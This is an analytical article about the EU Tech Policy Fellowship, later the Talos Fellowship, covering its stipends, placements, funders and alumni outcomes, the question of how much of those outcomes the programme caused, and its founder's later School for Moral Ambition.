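Placements grew from three or four months to about five in 2023, and then to between four and six. The midpoint of the expected stipend range rose from €1,500 to €2,000 a month, and because the organisers now paid for up to six months, the most a fellow could receive rose from €7,000 to €13,500. The flat rate of €2,000 a month in summer 2024 lowered that maximum to €12,000. It was simpler to administer than a range, but didn't account for whether a fellow lived at home or rented in Brussels.

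Longer placements benefit both hosts and fellows. A new analyst needs several weeks to become useful, so a host that supervises someone for three months gets little finished work in return. Fellows have more time to publish something, meet people and apply for jobs while they still have an income. However, the same money supports fewer people.

The organisers named no hosts in the 2023 call. For 2024 they gave the Centre for European Policy Studies and The Future Society as examples, which they had also named in 2022. By the end of 2024 Talos Network counted 17 think tank placements, and reported that fellows had worked at organisations including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The work had therefore widened beyond traditional Brussels policy research.

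Training for Good said in its hiring notice that it was adding a second annual cohort, doubling the programme's size, because early signs suggested that the programme had been "highly effective". It had supported about 30 fellows so far and expected to support more than 30 in 2024 alone. It had also commissioned an external evaluation, which it expected to publish in early 2024. Charity Entrepreneurship had announced that review for October 2023 and said it would estimate the fellowship's counterfactual impact. The organisers therefore committed to doubling the programme before they had the evaluation's results. The AI Act was close to adoption and the European AI Office was about to recruit, which may have given them good reason to act on weak evidence.

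### The route into the EU institutions

The application-support track continued largely unchanged in 2023. In the 2024 calls, a training track replaced it. Fellows on the new track received the course, the summit and personal coaching, but the calls offered them no stipend. The track's stated aims did not include the Commission or party politics, the old track's main destinations.

The change may have been smaller in practice. In its profile of the charity, Charity Entrepreneurship still described the second track of the 2024 programme as support for careers in the Commission and party politics. Either the profile repeated an old description, or the organisers kept giving the same advice under a new name.

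For people without a placement, the new track was cheaper to run and easier to join, because they no longer had to set aside a month for job applications. It was less suited to people who wanted to go straight into an institution. Cillian_ listed two early-career routes into the institutions, the Commission's paid five-month Blue Book traineeship and a junior assistant post with a member of the European Parliament after the 2024 elections. He listed the future AI Office under mid-career opportunities. On that view, a graduate would normally need some experience first, and a think tank placement was a sensible way to get it.

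The summer 2024 timetable happened to fit the Commission traineeship well. Applications for traineeships starting in March opened the previous August, during the fellowship's course. A fellow could apply then, work at a think tank from September to January, and move to the Commission in March. The organisers did not present the two programmes as a sequence, and fellows had to win the traineeship in open competition.

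Placing fellows inside the institutions would have been more direct, but at the end of 2024 this was still only one of Talos Network's ideas for a new stream. The organisation later sought €200,000 in an appeal, *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, to broaden its base of funders, and connected this with opening up placements in government. Its dependence on a few donors had apparently become an obstacle to such placements.

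### Who paid for the later editions

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help effective altruists work together or change careers, gave $114,411 for the 2023 edition. This was more than four times its average grant in the first half of that year. In the fund's grant report, *June 2023*, Barnes and Zhang (2023) explain that most of the money would pay stipends for eight graduates on think tank placements. Eight stipends for five months would have cost €70,000 to €90,000, leaving fairly little for anything else.

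The explanation is much fuller than the single line the Long-Term Future Fund published about its grant for the first edition. Michelle Hutchinson, who investigated the application, thought the model sensible because think tanks and graduates both tend to lack money. She found the first fellows impressive and the references very positive. She also gave weight to the fact that three of five participants in the first edition already had permanent jobs in EU policy. However, Training for Good reported twelve fellows in that edition, of whom three would be a quarter rather than a majority. The fund may have counted only some of those on placements.

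Barnes and Zhang also report a worry that the fellowship might draw people into EU policy who could have done more good in US policy. The fund's managers disagreed about how serious this was, and found that the organisers were already thinking carefully about it. The citizenship rule limited the risk, since most US government jobs are closed to EU citizens who are not also US citizens. The 2023 call, like the first, referred people interested in the United States to Open Philanthropy's fellowship.

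Open Philanthropy then became the main funder. According to its description, it recommended two grants to Training for Good, totaling $461,069, for two cohorts of the seven-month fellowship and the charity's general running costs. Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2025) dates the award to January 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, so its record of the date would normally be authoritative.

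The $461,069 probably paid for the winter and summer cohorts of 2024, and January 2025 is more likely to be the date when the funders published or closed the record. At the end of 2023, Training for Good wrote that Open Philanthropy was its main funder and that it had enough money for the programme until about December 2024. The grants' description matches the two cohorts it planned for 2024. By January 2025 the fellowship had a new name and belonged to Talos Network, which Open Philanthropy was already funding separately. Good Ventures mentions support for Talos Network in July 2024, perhaps the $662,378 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support*. A funder would have had little reason to pay the old charity for the old programme six months later.

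## What became of the fellows and of the programme after 2024

### The split and the new name

By the end of 2024 Training for Good had split into Talos Network, which took over the policy fellowship, and Tarbell, which took over the journalism fellowship. David Conrad, Talos Network's talent lead, wrote in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, an appeal on the donation site Manifund, that each organisation's 2024 budget was more than $1.5 million. Crosson was interim executive director of Talos Network but was about to leave to run Tarbell. Conrad's list of the team includes neither van Putten nor Thompson, so Crosson's departure would leave the policy fellowship with none of its founders.

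Talos Network warned donors in late 2024 that its funds would run out in January 2025 and that it might have to pause its work. Conrad's appeal raised nothing. The spring 2025 cohort went ahead anyway, so the money must have come from elsewhere, most likely larger donors.

The organisers' case for Europe changed too. In 2024 they still cited a potential Brussels Effect, and added that Donald Trump's return to the presidency might weaken American regulation and so make the EU more important. In its 2025 appeal, Talos Network argued first that the EU was already putting binding rules for the most advanced AI into practice and needed people who could draft and enforce them. It also saw signs of a Brussels Effect in some American state laws.

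### The Talos Fellowship in 2025 and 2026

The programme's design has hardly changed since 2024. Applicants for spring 2025 still chose between a training track and a placement track, according to the job-seekers' notice *Talos Fellowship* (Ogar, 2024). A later notice with the same title, with a deadline of 25 October 2025, listed an eight-week online course, seven days in Brussels and the chance of a paid placement of four to six months. The call that closed in April 2026 listed the same three parts.

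During the course, fellows now write a policy brief, which the October 2025 notice describes as publishable. It resembles the policy proposal of the 2023 edition, but a published brief also gives a fellow something to show employers.

Fellows now have a wider choice of hosts. The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies, both hosts in 2022, still take fellows. OECD.AI, the AI policy platform of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has joined them, so Talos Network has carried out part of its 2024 plan to add international organisations. Other hosts include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and SaferAI, a French AI risk management non-profit. The Centre for Future Generations reported in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that one think tank took three fellows that month, two for its work on advanced AI and one for its work on future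 scenarios. Talos Network paid for the placements.

Israel Mason-Williams, a doctoral student in AI in Britain, described the spring 2025 edition in *Israel Mason-Williams: My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (2025). He was one of 20 fellows and followed the programme for three months alongside his doctorate. Each week the group read about and debated subjects such as compute governance and the geopolitics of AI, both already in the 2022 draft syllabus. Guest speakers included Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, who works on policy for AI chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the fellows discussed it straight away.

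In Brussels they met staff of the European AI Office, the Commission's digital policy department and non-profits. They also practised pitching a new policy and took workshops on the EU policy cycle and strategic communication. The week ended in the bars of Place du Luxembourg, next to the European Parliament, where many people who work in EU politics drink on Thursdays. Mason-Williams did not report taking a placement. He later organised events for alumni in London, wrote a paper arguing that AI policy needs more reproducible research, and presented it at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.

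The largest change since 2024 is the Policy Leaders Programme, a separate programme for experienced people that Talos Network announced for 2026. Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications in 2026* lists its terms. People with at least eight years of experience can apply for a 12-month placement, which pays €5,000 a month in Brussels. Those with at least twelve years can take only the training and use it in their current jobs. The online course was due to run from 10 September to 22 October 2026, at about ten hours a week, with a summit in Brussels from 3 to 9 October.

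Talos Network justified the new programme by saying that senior people could step directly into influential posts and that hosts had described a shortage of them as a major bottleneck. It admitted that the idea was untested and that such fellows might achieve less than it hoped. Senior fellows also cost more. In 2025 Talos told donors that €50,000 would fund one senior placement, but twelve months at €5,000 a month comes to €60,000 before other expenses.

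### Where the alumni went

Nearly all the figures on the fellows' careers come from Talos Network. In late 2024 it counted 66 graduates and reported that most of those from 2022 and 2023 had moved into "highly impactful AI policy roles". A year later it counted 83 alumni, 58 of whom (70%) had moved into roles that contributed directly to AI policy and safety. Their employers included the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute, the OECD and national parliaments.

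Talos Network did not explain which roles counted towards the 70%, whether temporary posts were included, or how it treated people who already worked in the field. A doctoral student in AI who now also writes about AI policy might or might not count. In the same appeal, it put its alumni network at more than 100 people, which may include fellows who had only recently finished. If only the 58 were in relevant roles out of 100 alumni, the share would be 58%. Both figures are above the share implied by the organisation's own target for 2030, which according to Conrad is more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people in AI policy careers, or about half.

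The most striking result is that one alum co-chaired a working group on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements for these models, including risk assessment, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Someone who helps lead the drafting probably has much more influence on the code than a junior analyst who comments on it. Charity Entrepreneurship had earlier reported that other alumni were advising members of the European Parliament on the Act, and that one had co-founded an AI think tank that worked with the United Nations.

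Talos Network also told donors that an independent survey had ranked it "the #2 source of AI policy talent globally". That survey, *Survey results* (2025), was by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, and drew on answers from 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours listed the programmes that more than one respondent had mentioned as good steps for upskilling, with BlueDot's courses first and the Talos Fellowship second.

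Second place reflects well on Talos, but the question was not limited to policy, so the answers do not rank where employers find policy staff. MATS, in third place, mainly trains technical researchers. 80,000 Hours gave no counts, so second place might rest on only a few mentions. It also did not name the respondents, some of whom may run organisations that host Talos fellows.

### How much of this the fellowship caused

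Even if all 58 alumni have excellent jobs, the fellowship is not necessarily the reason, since some would have found similar work without it. One member of the first cohort was already finishing a doctorate at Stanford, and one of the three fellows who joined the Centre for Future Generations in 2025 had already completed another research fellowship. When several programmes train the same person, each can count that person's later job as a success.

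Tougher selection makes this problem worse, because the more carefully an organiser picks candidates who are likely to succeed, the harder it is to judge the training by their success. The first edition took twelve of 32 applicants. For spring 2025, nearly 1,000 people applied for what Mason-Williams remembered as 20 places, an acceptance rate of about 2%. Talos Network presented the growth in applications as a reason to donate, but the growth shows that people want the programme, not how well the training works.

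Fellows also displace other candidates, which reduces the gain further. Suppose 33 of the 83 alumni would have entered the field anyway, so the fellowship added 25 people. Suppose also that each of them took a job from a candidate who would have done three-quarters as much good in it. The total gain would then equal the work of about six people. These numbers are invented, but they show how far a reasonable estimate could fall below 58.

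The estimate could also be too harsh. A placement that Talos Network pays for is often an extra post, so the fellow may displace nobody during the placement. A candidate who loses a job to a fellow may do useful work elsewhere, and the fellowship may help people who would have entered the field anyway to enter sooner or do better work.

A commenter on the 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the organisers' list of main uncertainties left out the one the commenter considered biggest, which was whether Talos fellows did more to reduce existential risk from AI "than the counterfactual hire". As of September 2026, the organisers had not replied under the post.

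The best available argument for a large difference comes from *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a February 2026 forum post by a group of current and former Commission staff. They argue that an effective altruist who joins a government usually replaces someone with very different values and no particular interest in the scale of a problem. They estimate that only about two dozen people in the EU institutions have links to effective altruism, while the Commission alone employs around 32,000. A commenter who knew the institutions disagreed, and described many idealistic officials, especially in health and environment, who are much like effective altruists but may never have heard of the movement.

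The argument is stronger for some employers than for others. A fellow at a think tank founded to reduce risks from AI probably replaces somebody who shares that aim. The same may be true in the AI Office's safety unit. In 2026 the unit had more than 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The fellowship had dropped cybersecurity from its announced subjects after the first edition. But the employers who answered 80,000 Hours found European citizens with knowledge of AI hard to hire. Each additional trained person matters more if the next candidate is much weaker or does not exist.

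Charity Entrepreneurship's profile of Training for Good describes a measure called "impact and counterfactual adjusted career changes". The name implies that Training for Good would weigh each career change by how much good the new job did and how likely the change would have been without the programme. Results would take at least a year to appear, and in 2023 Training for Good had little reliable data. An external review was planned for that October, and the charity promised to share it in full with donors by default and to publish as much of it as it could.

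Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 appeal cites that review or gives a figure for adjusted career changes. The reviewers may have finished it and given it only to donors. Still, it is odd that Talos Network chose to present a list of recommended courses, since a favourable result would have been far better evidence. With close to 1,000 applicants in a round, it could now run a fairly cheap test of its own by comparing the later careers of applicants it narrowly rejected with those of fellows it narrowly accepted.

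### One large donor

Most of Talos Network's money has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In the 2025 appeal, the organisers described this dependence as probably the main obstacle to new kinds of placement. They wrote that governments and think tanks can be sensitive about who pays the outsiders they take in, and that some have rules against accepting staff funded by a single American donor.

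The concern is understandable, because a ministry that helps enforce the AI Act would have to explain why a foreign foundation was paying one of its junior staff. But the organisers named no institution that had refused a fellow for this reason. They were more careful in their list of uncertainties than in the main text, writing only that early evidence suggested the source of money mattered, though not decisively for every role. They were also unsure whether government placements do more good than think-tank placements.

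The €200,000 they sought was part of a projected 2026 budget of €2.5 million. It would pay for ten fellows in government, at their price of €20,000 for a six-month junior placement. Funding from this source might satisfy an institution that cares only about who pays its own fellow, but it would do less to satisfy one that objects to Talos Network's finances as a whole, because the organisation expected to raise about 80% of the budget from previous donors.

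The appeal gives €1,000 as the cost of supporting one fellow at the Brussels summit. A year earlier the organisers had put the cost of the whole event at $60,000, or $3,000 per fellow for a cohort of 20. The lower figure probably covers travel and accommodation but not the venue and staff.

A second American donor has since contributed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI and also hosts fellows, published a grant of $129,000 on 17 July 2026 in *Talos Network* (2026), enough for about six junior placements. The grant makes Talos Network slightly less dependent on one funder but no less dependent on American money.

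### Van Putten and the School for Moral Ambition

Van Putten now applies a similar model in other fields. He co-founded the School for Moral Ambition with the historian Rutger Bregman and three others, according to the school's *A movement of ambitious idealists*. The Amsterdam foundation encourages people to leave comfortable careers to work on neglected problems. He directed its fellowships when they began in 2024 and has since become its executive director.

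For the first cohort, his team chose 22 people from 653 applicants in four rounds over two months. The fellows spent a week in workshops and two weeks studying on their own, then went to Brussels to learn how European politics works. In October 2024 they started six months at host organisations (School for Moral Ambition, *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships*). The EU Tech Policy Fellowship followed a similar sequence, and the two programmes share some hosts, including the Centre for European Policy Studies.

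| | Talos Fellowship | Policy Leaders Programme | Moral Ambition fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | People early in their careers | People with at least 8 years' experience (12 for training alone) | People with at least 5 years' experience |
| Training | 8 weeks online and a week in Brussels | 6 weeks online, including a week in Brussels | 1 month |
| Placement | 4 to 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
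| Monthly pay in Brussels | €2,000 in summer 2024 | €5,000 | €4,000 before tax |

The main difference is the participants' work experience. Training for Good decided in 2022 to work with people in their first five years of work, while the School requires at least five years of experience. Van Putten explained in 2024 that experienced professionals already have valuable skills, so hosts benefit from the start. Talos Network reached a similar view a year later, when it announced its own programme for senior people.

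He does not trace the School's model to the earlier fellowship in *Europe's biggest policy fights need more than politicians*, his 2026 article on the programme, but the reasoning is similar. He argues that campaigns on food, tobacco and tax have good ideas and political support but too few skilled people, because the labour market draws such people into private companies. The School for Moral Ambition's *The Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained* says the programme combines a salary, training and a placement because people who want to change fields have to pay rent while they retrain, and also need to build credibility and find the right job. Training for Good had made much the same case for graduates.

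Van Putten reports that most of the first European cohort stayed in their new fields and that several took permanent jobs with their hosts. He thinks this suggests that the model works. As with the Talos figures, these results don't show how many would have made the change without help. The effect may be larger than at Talos, since an advertising professional is less likely to move to a tobacco campaign than a graduate who already studies AI policy is to join an AI think tank.

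The School lists "AI in Europe" among its causes but does not yet offer a fellowship in it. The School for Moral Ambition's *Career Fellowships* describes placements only in food, tobacco and tax, with the next applications due to open in spring 2027. In making the case for working on AI in 2022, van Putten and his colleagues wrote of a global catastrophe. The School instead points out that the United States controls 74% of the world's computing power and Europe less than 7%, and warns that whoever owns this power will write the rules.

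Van Putten has apparently kept an interest in AI policy. On 31 March 2025 a commenter called Jan-Willem replied to the forum post *What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble* (2025). Van Putten had announced the 2024 fellowship on the same forum under that name. Joris wrote the post after a week in Brussels on a course for people who want to help animals through policy. Jan-Willem wrote that he had heard of several people under 30 with a relatively large influence on AI and biological risks in the Commission, and suggested that these fields might offer more opportunities because they were newer.

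Joris thought this plausible but had heard mixed accounts. The group had met three Commission staff with links to effective altruism. One doubted having had any impact in two years, while another believed he had influenced quite a few things for the better. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, offers an explanation based on their experience: most jobs there have little impact, and influence depends less on rank than on working in the right unit. A few officials largely control whole chapters of a proposed law. Two alumni at the Commission could therefore differ enormously in what they achieve, but Talos Network has published only where its alumni work.
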